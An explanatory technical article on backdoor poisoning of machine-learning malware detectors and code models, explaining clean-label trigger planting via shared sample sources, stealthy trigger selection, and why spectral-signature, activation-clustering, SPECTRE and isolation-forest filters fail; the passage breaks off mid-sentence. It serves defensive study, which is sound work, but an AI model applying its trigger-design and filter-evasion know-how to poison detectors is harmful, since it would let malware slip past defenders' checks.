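# Why backdoor filters built for images fail on malware feature data

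## Malware feature vectors, poisoned training data and how a filter is scored

A machine-learning malware detector classifies files as malicious or benign using patterns it learned from labelled files. Security companies run such detectors on customers' machines as a first check before a file executes. Training one takes an enormous number of example files, and many companies get a large part of them from outside, so attackers can plant their own files in the supply. In a backdoor attack, the planted files share a backdoor trigger, a fixed set of feature values that the model learns to treat as a sign of the attacker's chosen class. The detector then classifies malware carrying the trigger as benign, but works normally on everything else.

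Researchers first studied backdoors of this kind in image recognition, and most of the defences come from there too. A common defence is to filter the training data by scoring every sample for suspiciousness, removing the most suspicious and retraining on the rest. Two of the filters most often tried on malware data, spectral signatures and activation clustering, were originally developed for neural networks. A third, the isolation forest, is a general anomaly detector. All three have had mixed results on malware, in large part because the data and models are very different from those in image recognition.

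### How outside files reach the training set

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how security companies usually get their training data. Anyone can upload a file to a threat-intelligence platform such as VirusTotal, which runs it through a pool of antivirus engines and records their verdicts. Security companies buy the files with those verdicts attached, add a smaller collection that they have vetted themselves, extract numerical features from all the files and train a model. According to the paper, a good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of samples. Benign software is a particular problem because it is too varied for anyone to inspect all of it by hand. It includes in-house programs, many versions of the same product and the same code built with different compilers.

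AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, records a case in which someone used a code-mutating tool to produce variants of one ransomware family, which ended up on VirusTotal. Some of the variants would not run but were still counted as members of the family. The case is evidence that strangers can get manipulated files into a shared source of malware samples. Because the files were malicious and labelled as malicious, it is not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor this way.

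In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to benign programs and uploads them, so that a model trained on them learns to associate the trigger with benign files. The attacker uses benign programs because the training labels come from antivirus engines that the attacker does not control. If the attacker uploaded malware containing the trigger, the engines would probably label it malicious, and the model would learn to associate the trigger with malware. The engines correctly label the altered benign programs as benign. Severi and colleagues checked this by scanning altered benign files with two commercial antivirus engines, and none of the labels changed.

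The assumption that attackers cannot influence labels is a simplification, since *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes ways in which outsiders can influence the labels that antivirus engines assign. When the assumption holds, the easiest defence fails, because a defender who looks for wrong labels will find none. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, makes the same point about looking for wrong labels among clean-label poisons in images. However, all the poison is then among the samples labelled benign, so a filter can ignore the samples labelled malware.

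### EMBER: Windows files as a few thousand mixed numbers

Most experiments on Windows malware use EMBER, a public benchmark with data on 1.1 million Windows executables (Anderson and Roth, 2018). Copyright law prevents the sharing of most benign programs, so the release contains features instead of the files. The labelled training set has 300,000 benign and 300,000 malicious samples. The labels are conservative, since no engine on VirusTotal flagged the benign files and more than 40 flagged each malicious one. Anderson and Roth therefore call the dataset relatively "easy".

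The features are static, meaning software reads them from the file without running it. Version 1 turns each file into a vector of 2,351 numbers of very different kinds. Some are sizes and counts, such as the file's length in bytes or the number of functions it imports from system libraries. Others are yes-or-no flags, such as whether the file has a digital signature. One is the timestamp in the file's header. There are also two histograms of 256 entries each. The first gives the share of the file that each possible byte value makes up, and the second relates byte values to the local entropy (roughly, the randomness) of the bytes around them.

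The largest block holds hashed strings. Programs can import too many different named functions for a fixed-length vector to give each name its own entry. EMBER therefore hashes each name into one of a fixed number of bins, and the vector records what landed in each bin. Unrelated names can share a bin. Imported libraries get 256 bins, individual imported functions 1,024 and exported functions 128. Together these 1,408 entries make up about 60% of the vector, and the hashed properties of the file's sections add more.

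Anderson and Roth print a sample record whose features differ widely in scale. The file is 33,334 bytes long, imports 41 functions and has a timestamp of 1,365,446,976 (a date in April 2013, in seconds since 1970). The byte histogram in the same vector contains fractions that add up to one. Anyone who computes distances between such vectors has to decide how to handle these differences in scale. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) rescales the features for all its models so that no one group dominates.

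"EMBER" can refer to several datasets. The 2018 edition uses version 2 of the feature set, which has 2,381 features. Elastic, the company behind the official code repository, says the main changes in version 2 are a new group of features describing the file's data directories (the tables that point to its resources, debug data and so on) and a revised treatment of imports. It also warns that the 2018 samples were deliberately chosen to be harder than the 2017 ones, so results on the two editions are not strictly comparable.

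*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger successor, with more than 3.2 million files in six formats. Version 3 of the features has 2,568 dimensions. The additions include details of code-signing certificates, 76 string patterns and 88 indicators for errors and warnings from parsing the file. Labelling is less strict than in 2018. A file counts as malicious if five unrelated antivirus products detect it, and as benign only if a fresh scan at least 30 days later still finds no detections. The Win64 subset, which contains 64-bit Windows programs, has 520,000 training files and has mattered most for backdoor research so far.

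### Drebin: Android apps as half a million switches

Drebin is both an Android malware detector and the dataset that goes with it. In *Drebin*, Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) collected apps between August 2010 and October 2012. They ran each app through ten antivirus scanners and counted it as malicious if at least two detected it. The final dataset has 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps, so malware makes up only about 4% of it, compared with half of EMBER's labelled set.

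Each feature is a string that an app may contain. Four of the eight groups come from the manifest, the file in which an Android app declares what it is and what it needs: hardware components, requested permissions, the names of the app's own components, and the system events it listens for. The other four come from the disassembled code: calls to restricted system functions, the permissions the app actually uses, calls that often turn up in malware, and network addresses. Arp and colleagues gave each of the roughly 545,000 distinct strings in the collection its own dimension. An app's vector has a 1 for each string the app contains and a 0 everywhere else.

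An app can have no more 1s than it has strings, no matter how many strings other apps contribute, so almost all of its 545,000 entries are zero. Each entry has a readable name, such as the permission to send text messages, because the features are not hashed. None of the features are sizes or timestamps.

### The models, and how to tell which features they use

Three kinds of model recur in this work. The standard one for EMBER is a set of gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree tests one feature of a file at a time (for example, whether the file is larger than a certain size) until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Anderson and Roth used the LightGBM library with its default settings, 100 trees of 31 leaves each. With false alarms on fewer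 than 0.1% of benign files, their model detected about 93% of malware. MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, detected 92.2% with roughly a million parameters, against fewer than 10,000 for the trees. The trees also took three hours to train, against ten days for MalConv, which helps explain why they became the baseline.

Drebin's detector is simpler still. A linear support vector machine, or linear SVM, learns one weight for each feature and places the boundary between the classes so as to leave the widest possible margin on either side. Because the features are all 0 or 1, an app's score is just the sum of the weights of the strings it contains:

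f(x) = Σ w_s, summed over the strings s that occur in app x.

If the score exceeds a threshold, the app counts as malware. Arp and colleagues detected 94% of malware this way, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The third model, EmberNN, is a neural network that Severi and colleagues built for the EMBER features. It is a feed-forward network of four densely connected layers, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. Each hidden layer computes a new vector of values for the file, called its latent representation. Neither the trees nor the linear SVM has hidden layers. Before any poisoning, EmberNN was slightly more accurate than LightGBM on the same data.

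With thousands of features in play, both attackers and defenders want to know which ones drive a model's decisions. An attribution is a score for how much each feature contributed to one prediction, and the usual method in this literature is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP breaks a prediction f(x) into a sum:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M,

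where φ₀ is the model's average output and each other φ belongs to one of the M features. To get these values, imagine starting from the average output and revealing the file's features one at a time, noting each time how far the expected prediction moves. The size of a move can depend on what one has already revealed, so SHAP averages over every possible order. (Doing this exactly is usually too slow, and practical versions approximate it.)

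For a linear model with features assumed to be independent, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. If a permission has a weight of 0.8 and one app in ten requests it, an app that requests it gets an attribution of 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72 for that feature, and an app that does not gets 0.8 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.08. In a malware detector, positive attributions push the prediction towards "malicious" and negative ones towards "benign".

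Summing the absolute attributions of each feature over many files gives a rough ranking of the features by importance. An attacker can use this ranking to choose the features for a trigger, and a defender can use it to limit the search for poison to the top few dozen features, an attribution-selected subspace.

### Two kinds of trigger

A trigger occupies very little of the vector, less than 1% of the dimensions in the experiments cited here. Many features, especially the hashed ones, are hard for an attacker to set at will in a working program, and experiments that account for this leave most of them unchanged. In their tests of realistic attacks on EMBER, Severi and colleagues limited the trigger to 17 of 2,351 features. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) limited it to 17 of 2,381 for the 2018 edition and 19 of 2,568 for EMBER2024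 Win64.

A filter's success depends most on which values the trigger sets. A rare-value trigger uses values that seldom occur in clean benign files, either individually or in combination, in which case each value may be common on its own. A model easily learns the link between trigger and label because few clean files with similar values contradict it. The poisoned files also resemble one another, and nothing else in the data, in the features the trigger sets.

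A co-occurring-value trigger uses values that already appear together in many clean benign files. Severi and colleagues found hundreds or thousands of clean Windows files that matched their triggers of this kind, even when the trigger had as many as 32 features. Their rare-value triggers stopped matching any clean file after three or four features. *Poisoning static malware classification*, a set of lecture slides on the same work by Severi, Meyer and colleagues, describes this as a trade-off. Rare-value triggers are easier for the model to memorise but leave identifiable points, while co-occurring-value triggers stay close to real data and are stealthier. The stealthier triggers often make the attack weaker, though how much depends on the model and on which benign files carry the poison.

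### Scoring a filter

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal a backdoor. When Severi and colleagues poisoned LightGBM, its accuracy on clean test files changed by less than 0.1% on average. To score a filter, researchers need measures that concern the poison directly, which they can compute because they planted the poison and know where it is.

Poison recall is the share of poisoned training samples that the filter removes. The false-removal rate is the share of clean benign samples that it removes by mistake. Many filters only rank samples by suspiciousness, and the user decides what share to discard, called the removal budget. Published budgets vary a good deal. For spectral signatures, Severi and colleagues discarded 15% of the benign samples, and Utomo and colleagues set their budget to 2%. For a filter without such a setting, the share it removed can be used as the budget.

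A filter's recall can be judged only against its budget, the number of samples it discards. Suppose a training set has 300,000 samples labelled benign, of which 6,000 (2%) are poisoned, and a filter discards 45,000 samples (15%), including 900 poisoned ones. Its recall is 15%, the same as would be expected from discarding 45,000 samples at random. The remaining data is no cleaner than before, because 5,100 of the 255,000 samples left are poisoned, which is still 2%. A filter that caught only 300 poisoned samples would have made the data worse, raising the poisoned proportion to a little over 2.2%.

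Random removal would catch 900 poisons on average, with a standard deviation of about 27, so it would hardly ever catch 1,000. A filter that did catch 1,000 would still be nearly useless, because 5,000 poisons would remain.

| Filter in the invented example | Samples discarded | Poisons removed | Poison recall | Clean files removed | False-removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 15% budget | 45,000 | 900 | 15% | 44,100 | 15.0% |
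| Good, 15% budget | 45,000 | 5,400 | 90% | 39,600 | 13.5% |
| Perfect ranking, 15% budget | 45,000 | 6,000 | 100% | 39,000 | 13.3% |
| Random, 2% budget | 6,000 | 120 | 2% | 5,880 | 2.0% |
| Moderate, 2% budget | 6,000 | 3,600 | 60% | 2,400 | 0.8% |

The false-removal rate hardly moves between the random filter and the perfect one at a 15% budget. That is arithmetic. If a fraction p of the benign samples is poisoned, the budget is b and the recall is r, then

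false-removal rate = (b − r·p) / (1 − p).

With p at 2%, even full recall takes only 2 percentage points off the numerator, so the numerator depends almost entirely on the budget. A filter that discards 45,000 samples to find 6,000 poisons must throw away at least 39,000 clean files. A smaller budget discards fewer clean files but leaves less room for error, and full recall is impossible with a budget below 2%. In practice, the defender has to guess p.

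The harm from losing 39,000 clean files depends on which files they are. A filter that looks for unusual samples will presumably tend to discard unusual benign software, which training sets already cover badly.

The last measure is the attack success rate, which evaluates the model. After filtering, the experimenter retrains the detector and tests it on malware carrying the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of malware that the retrained detector classifies as benign, among samples that would be detected without the trigger. Utomo and colleagues report this rate. Severi and colleagues report its complement, accuracy on triggered malware, so a lower value means a stronger attack. An accuracy of 30% corresponds to an attack success rate of 70%.

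Higher recall doesn't always lower attack success, because a backdoor can work with a fraction of the original poison. In one set of tests, Severi and colleagues let the attacker choose features freely and planted only 1,500 poisoned files, equal to 0.25% of a 600,000-sample training set. Their strongest trigger still got more than half of the malware carrying it past LightGBM. In the invented example, a filter with 75% recall would leave the same number of poisoned files in the training set.

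## What the filters assume, and how they performed where they were developed

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both train a neural network on the suspect data and then search its latent representations for poisoned samples. Both methods assume that a network that has learned the trigger will represent triggered samples differently from clean ones. An isolation forest works directly on the feature vectors, without a network.

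### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed their filter for image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the samples with one particular label and record the latent representation R(x) of each, from a chosen hidden layer.
3. Subtract the average of these vectors, R̂, from each one, so that the set is centred on zero.
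4. Find the direction v in which the centred vectors vary most, known as the top singular vector.
5. Score each sample by its squared projection onto that direction, τ = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)².
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples expected.
7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain the network from scratch on what remains.

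Suppose the poisoned samples form a small group some distance from the clean ones. They add variation along the line between the two groups. If they add enough, that line becomes the direction of greatest variation, and the poisoned samples get high scores because they lie at its far end.

The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how to estimate averages when someone has corrupted part of the data. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes the original version, which repeats the search and the removal until no direction has an unusually large spread. Tran and colleagues do each step only once.

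### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues give an exact definition of when this works. Let D be the distribution of clean samples and W that of poisoned ones, with poison making up a fraction ε of the mixture. Let μ be the mean of the mixture and v its direction of greatest variance. D and W are ε-spectrally separable if there is a threshold t > 0 such that

P(|(x − μ) · v| > t) < ε for clean x, and

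P(|(x − μ) · v| < t) < ε for poisoned x.

So almost all the clean samples fall inside the threshold and almost all the poisoned ones fall outside it. In the earlier invented example, 6,000 of 300,000 samples are poisoned, so ε is 0.02. More than 5,880 of the poisoned samples must lie beyond the threshold, but nearly 5,880 clean ones may too. To be sure of catching 98% of the poison, a defender might have to discard nearly 4% of the data.

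They also prove that the groups are separable whenever

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where μ_D and μ_W are the means of the two groups and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With ε at 0.02, the squared gap must be at least 300σ², which makes the gap about 17σ. If 10% of the samples are poisoned, a gap of about 8σ is enough. These figures assume that the true means and variances are known. A version of the result for finite samples replaces the 6 with a 10, which raises the gap for 2% poison to about 22σ, and requires more samples as the number of dimensions grows.

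Rare poison needs a larger gap because it has less effect on the overall variance. A distance g between the two groups' means adds ε(1 − ε)g² to the variance along the line between them. With 2% poison, a gap of 7σ adds 0.96σ². The clean data may already have about that much variance in some unrelated direction, so the filter could easily choose the wrong direction. A gap of 17.3σ adds 5.9σ², enough to pull the direction of greatest variance close to the line between the groups.

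The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and smaller gaps can work in practice. Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary, and the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, so its bound is loose for well-behaved ones. Still, σ is the largest spread in any direction, including directions unrelated to the trigger, and this turned out to be a weakness even on images.

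### The original results on images

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In each test, they took 250 or 500 images from one class, added a small mark such as a single coloured pixel, and labelled them as another class. They took the latent representations from one of the last layers of a ResNet, a standard image classifier.

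The main results cover eight attacks, each tested with 500 and with 250 poisoned images. Before filtering, the networks put between 74% and 99.9% of triggered test images in the attacker's chosen class. With 500 poisoned images, the filter never missed more than seven. With 250, it found all of them in four of the eight attacks. In the worst case it missed 57, a poison recall of 77%, but that network had only partly learned the backdoor before filtering. After retraining, the share of triggered images put in the attacker's class was always within one percentage point of that for a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on normal images stayed at about 92–93%.

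The filter removed a modest share of the clean data. It discards 375 images to remove 250 poisoned ones, so even with perfect recall it loses 125 clean images, a false-removal rate of 2.5%. With 500 poisoned images, the rate is 5%.

The same calculation failed on the raw pixels. Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak to detect even after they switched off the random flips and shifts normally applied to training images, which would have moved the trigger. Images differ from one another in so many ways that one altered pixel is hard to detect. During training, however, the network learns to amplify the trigger because it strongly predicts the label of the poisoned images. Adding marked planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value of the latent representations by 35%, and adding marked cars to the cat class raised it by 85%. The second-largest values rose by only 8% and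 16%.

Finding the right direction was also necessary. When Tran and colleagues scored the latent representations by length alone, the scores of clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially. Projecting the representations onto a random direction did not separate the two groups either.

A varied class might be harder to filter because its data is more spread out even before poisoning. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class of pets and poisoned it with marked images of cars. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight tests. This is encouraging, but a class of cats and dogs is only mildly varied.

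### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also trained a network on the suspect data and examined one class at a time. Because distances become less informative in very high dimensions, they reduced each sample's values in the last hidden layer to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent sources of variation. They then ran k-means clustering with k = 2, which splits the samples into two groups so that each sample is as close as possible to its group's average.

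K-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, so a second stage has to decide whether either group is poison. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests:

- *Cluster size.* Clean classes tend to split fairly evenly. If the defender assumes that at most a certain share of a class is poisoned, a cluster smaller than that share is suspect.
- *Silhouette score.* This compares how close samples are to their own cluster with how close they are to the other one. A high score means that the data really does form two groups, and the smaller one is then suspect.
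- *Relabelling.* The defender retrains the network without one of the clusters and uses it to classify the samples left out. Clean samples should mostly get their original label back. Mislabelled poison should mostly get the label of the class it came from.

The relabelling score is the number of samples that keep their own label divided by the number that get the most common other label. Chen and colleagues treated a score below 1 as a sign of poison.

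They tried the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), on traffic signs from the LISA dataset, and on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. In each case they added a trigger to samples of one class and changed the label. With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, clustering correctly classified 99.97% of samples as clean or poisoned. It made no mistakes on the traffic signs with 15% or 33% poisoned, or on the reviews with 10% poisoned. They could not test lower rates on the traffic signs because the model did not learn the backdoor at 10% or less.

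Poisoned samples were again much harder to find in raw inputs. Clustering the MNIST pixels, with the same reduction to ten components, was 58.6% accurate with 10% poison. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, was 15.8%, compared with 99.96% for the latent representations. With 33% poison, accuracy on raw pixels rose to 90.8%, so clustering could find a large enough group of poisoned images without a network, at least on simple pictures of digits.

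The clusters were easier to produce than to interpret, as a selection of results for the second stage makes clear:

| Class | Samples in smaller cluster | Silhouette score | Relabelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1, 15% poisoned | 15% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Digit 1, clean | 42% | 0.11 | 8.92 |
| Digit 4, clean | 30% | 0.09 | 15.47 |
| Warning signs, 30% poisoned | 29% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Warning signs, clean | 45% | 0.09 | 5.83 |
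| Negative reviews, 10% poisoned | 9% | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Negative reviews, clean | 44% | 0.07 | 315.5 |

The poisoned warning signs split in almost the same proportions as the clean images of the digit 4 and had the same silhouette score. Only relabelling distinguished them, so Chen and colleagues concluded that it was the best of the three tests.

They also checked whether natural variety within a class would mislead the clustering. In one experiment they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. The method still classified 99.9% of samples correctly. However, its success also depends on the trigger. The 2021 survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that poisoned and clean samples separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10.

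### Why wrong labels make poison easier to find

In all these experiments, the poisoned samples had the wrong label. An image of a plane with the trigger added, labelled as a bird, still looks like a plane. A network that has learned to tell planes from birds will detect the plane's features, and it can fit the label only by giving the trigger enough weight to override them. Its latent representation of the image therefore differs from that of a real bird by containing both traces of a plane and a strong response to the trigger.

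Tran and colleagues attribute the strong signal to the backdoor changing an example's label. Chen and colleagues suggest that poisoned samples stay near the class they came from, which the network has to keep separate from the target class. The network has no such reason to separate different kinds of sample within a class. They support this with a plot of the merged-digits experiment, in which the poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s lie close to the genuine ones, while the 7s, 8s and 9s are much less clearly separated from one another.

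Clean-label poisoning removes most of this contrast. The poisoned programs really are benign, so their ordinary features already give the network plenty of evidence for their label, and the trigger only adds to it. Their latent representations should start out among those of other benign programs. The gap between the two groups is then likely to be smaller, though a trigger that the network has learned well can still produce one.

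The consequences are worse for activation clustering. Its relabelling test, which worked best on images, retrains the network without a cluster and checks whares the samples go back to their true class. Clean-label poison is already labelled with its true class, so a detector retrained without a cluster of altered benign programs should still classify most of them as benign, and the cluster would pass as clean. That leaves only the two weaker tests.

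Even in clean-label attacks on images, the poisoned samples aren't always ordinary members of their class in the way that a lightly altered benign program is. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes a type of attack that blends an image with features of another class before adding the trigger. The resulting image still looks correctly labelled to a human.

### SPECTRE: correcting for the spread of the clean data

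Hayase and colleagues found that spectral signatures, the filter developed by Tran and colleagues, could fail even on mislabelled images. They added varying numbers of poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, using a single pixel as the trigger. With 125 poisoned images, the attack worked on 63% of triggered test images. The filter removed the backdoor completely when there were 512 or more poisoned images, but failed when there were between 64 and 256. In that range, it removed mostly clean images, which left the retrained network more vulnerable than it would have been without filtering. Tran and colleagues had tested 250 and 500, so most of the range where the filter fails was below their smallest test.

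The cause is the unrelated variation mentioned above. As an invented example, suppose that clean latent representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and that 2% of the samples are poisoned and lie 15 units from the clean mean in the second direction. That is 15 standard deviations away, but it raises the variance in that direction only from 1 to about 5.4. The variance in the first direction is 100, so the filter picks that one, where the poisoned samples look normal. According to Hayase and colleagues, this is common in real data and made the older filter fail under most of the attacks they tried.

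SPECTRE deals with this by whitening the data, or rescaling it so that the clean samples have the same variance in every direction. In the example, the clean variance would then be 1 in both directions, and the poison would make the second stand out clearly.

But the defender doesn't know which samples are clean. Whitening with the variances of the whole dataset would shrink the second direction by its inflated variance of 5.4, leaving every direction with a variance of exactly 1. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) includes a proof that this can defeat the filter, because searching for the most variable direction then amounts to picking one at random. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which approximates the mean and covariance of the clean data even though some samples are poisoned.

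This estimator's guarantee assumes that the clean data follows a Gaussian distribution, and it requires a number of samples that grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had only 5,000 samples per class for 4,096 dimensions, which was far too few, so they first projected the data onto a smaller number of dimensions, k, and wrote a separate procedure for choosing k. If k is too small, the projection may lose the direction that reveals the poison, and if it is too large, the estimate becomes unreliable. In one of their tests, a moderate k of 60 failed completely.

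The last step is the scoring. Once the data has been whitened, one could score each sample by its squared length, which takes in all directions equally, or by its squared projection onto the single most variable direction. The first works better when the poison is spread over many directions, and the second when it is concentrated in one. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score:

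τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1)),

where h is a whitened sample, Σ is the covariance of all the whitened samples, I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The parameter α controls how much extra weight the most variable directions get. At α = 0 the score is the squared length divided by k, and as α grows it approaches the single projection. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout.

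The compromise, α = 4, missed fewer poisoned images than either of the other scores. Of 500 images with a single-pixel trigger, it missed none, while scoring by length missed 3 and the single projection missed 118. A harder attack divided 250 poisoned images between two pixels, so that they did not all lie in one direction. Of these, α = 4 missed 30, scoring by length missed 69 and the single projection missed 97. In the single-pixel test that had shown the gap in the older filter, SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number of poisoned images.

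SPECTRE still needs latent representations and an estimate of ε, because it discards 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples. But it drops the requirement that the poison be large compared with the greatest spread in the clean data.

### Retuning the filter for models of program code

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the original settings for spectral signatures still make sense for neural networks that write short descriptions of Python functions. These networks take source code as text, so their inputs are very unlike a malware detector's feature vectors, but the work is a useful test of how well the filter transfers to new kinds of data.

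Earlier researchers had already modified the filter for code by scoring samples on the top ten directions instead of one. Le and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 directions, two networks for computing the latent representations (CodeBERT and CodeT5), and removal budgets of 10% and 15%. They tested these settings against three types of trigger at three poisoning rates. The fixed type inserts the same code every time, the grammatical type varies it at random, and the adaptive type fits it to the surrounding program. Each cell below gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, first with the usual settings and then with the best ones:

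| Trigger type | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% → 0% | 98.3% → 28.1% | 100% → 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4.3% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39.0% → 13.7% |

Le and colleagues count six cases out of nine in which the usual settings were not the best, although attack success differed between the usual and best settings in only five. Some of the differences were very large; with 5% grammatical triggers, the filter was either useless or almost completely effective, depending on its settings. But they identified the best settings by retraining the model and measuring how often the attack succeeded, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

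No single setting worked everywhere, either. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the average attack success rate after filtering was 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, though the differences were well within the margins of error. The defender would need to know the poisoning rate to choose well.

Le and colleagues also found that poison recall was a poor guide to whether the attack still worked. Across all their experiments, the rank correlation between recall and the failure of the attack was 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The share of the remaining data that was clean did better, at 0.76. For a fixed poisoning rate and removal budget, each of these measures determines the other, so the second can be more informative only when comparing different rates or budgets. That is a good reason to report both. (What they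 call the false-positive rate is the share of flagged samples that are clean, so their figures are not comparable with the false-removal rate used here.)

A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer language model for code, with 1% of the training data poisoned with fixed triggers. After filtering, more than 99.9% of the remaining samples were clean, but the attack still worked every time. Using 50 directions instead of ten did not affect that attack, though it halved the success rate of the other two types.

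### How representative the image results are

The early successes came under a narrow set of conditions, and many later defences were tested under similar ones. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Most of the attacks used wrong labels and visible triggers, and clean-label attacks were rare. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to evade it.

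Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on images, with several network designs and five attacks, one of them clean-label. Spectral signatures did badly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Averaged over attacks and networks, the attack success rate after filtering was 41% with 0.5% of the dataset poisoned, 64% with 1%, 80% with 5% and 95% with 20%. The filter often preserved accuracy on clean images but left the backdoor in place.

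A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, which is 1% of the dataset. Attackers usually give all the poisoned images the same wrong label, so a poisoning rate of 1% makes up about half of that class, and at 5% the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones by five to one. The separability condition assumes that poison is a minority of the class, and a filter that looks for a small unusual group can't be expected to work when that group is the majority. The result for 0.5% is the fairest of the four because only roughly a third of the class would be poisoned, but it is still poor.

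Abad and colleagues also used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several perform below their best. They did not test activation clustering. Their results and those on code suggest that the near-perfect recall reported in the original papers is a poor predictor of performance on other data, even when the model is a neural network that provides latent representations.

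### Isolation forests

Liu, Ting and Zhou published the isolation forest in 2008 as a general method for finding anomalies, nine years before the first backdoor attacks on neural networks that Abad and colleagues list. They compared it with other general methods and reported that it did well in both accuracy and speed, especially on large datasets. It was not made for images, and the original results do not cover poisoned training data.

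The method assumes that anomalies are few and different, and so are easy to separate from everything else. Hîji, in *Anomaly Detection*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of the data, normally 256 samples.
2. Pick a feature at random, and then a random cut point between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the subsample.
3. Divide the samples into those below the cut and those above it.
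4. Keep dividing each part in the same way until every sample is alone, the samples in a part are identical, or the tree reaches its depth limit.
5. Build many such trees, normally 100, each from a new subsample.
6. Pass every sample in the dataset through all the trees and count how many cuts it goes through in each.

A sample's path length is the number of cuts it takes to isolate it. For example, a file with an extremely unusual size is likely to end up alone after the first few cuts that involve size, while a typical file has many similar neighbours and takes longer to isolate. Cutting stops at a depth limit equal to the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size, which is 8 for 256 samples. Further cuts would add little, since the method only has to identify the samples with short paths. If several samples are still together at the limit, the algorithm adds to their path length an estimate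 of how many more cuts it would have taken to separate them.

The anomaly score is

s(x) = 2^(−E(h(x)) / c(n)),

where E(h(x)) is the average path length of sample x over all the trees and c(n) is the path length to be expected in a tree built from n samples:

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n.

H(i) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, or approximately ln(i) + 0.577. For a subsample of 256, c(n) is about 10.2, so a sample with an average path of 10.2 scores 0.5. An average path of 4 gives a score of about 0.76, and an average path of 12 gives about 0.44. The defender removes either every sample above a chosen score or the highest-scoring share of the data.

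An isolation forest doesn't use labels, a trained model or distances between samples, so it can run directly on EMBER or Drebin vectors, and rescaling a feature by a constant doesn't change its results. But it also can't benefit from a network that has learned to amplify the trigger, so whether a poisoned file gets a short path depends entirely on how unusual its feature values are.

Unlike ordinary anomalies, poisoned files also share the same trigger. Hîji describes masking, in which anomalies are so numerous that they hide one another, because a sample with several near-copies takes more cuts to isolate. Small subsamples reduce the problem. With 2% of the data poisoned, a subsample of 256 contains about five poisoned files on average. A tree can separate all five from the clean files with one well-placed cut if it happens to pick a feature in which the trigger's value is extreme.

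## Why tree and linear models give these filters nothing to inspect

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both start from a neural network's latent representations. LightGBM, the standard model for EMBER, and Drebin's linear SVM have no such representations. These models can still learn backdoors. In *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025), boosted trees trained on samples with a trigger reached an attack success rate of 100%. In *CatBack* (2025), Tajalli, Koffas and Picek attacked three neural networks and XGBoost, another implementation of boosted trees, on five datasets of ordinary tabular data. With 2% of the training data poisoned and mislabelled, the attack on XGBoost succeeded at least 95% of the time on every dataset. But for three of the defences they tried, they reported results only for the neural networks.

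### How a hidden layer amplifies a trigger

A network's first hidden layer multiplies the file's features x by a table of weights W, adds a constant vector b and applies a simple function to each entry, such as replacing negative values with zero. Before that last step, the result is

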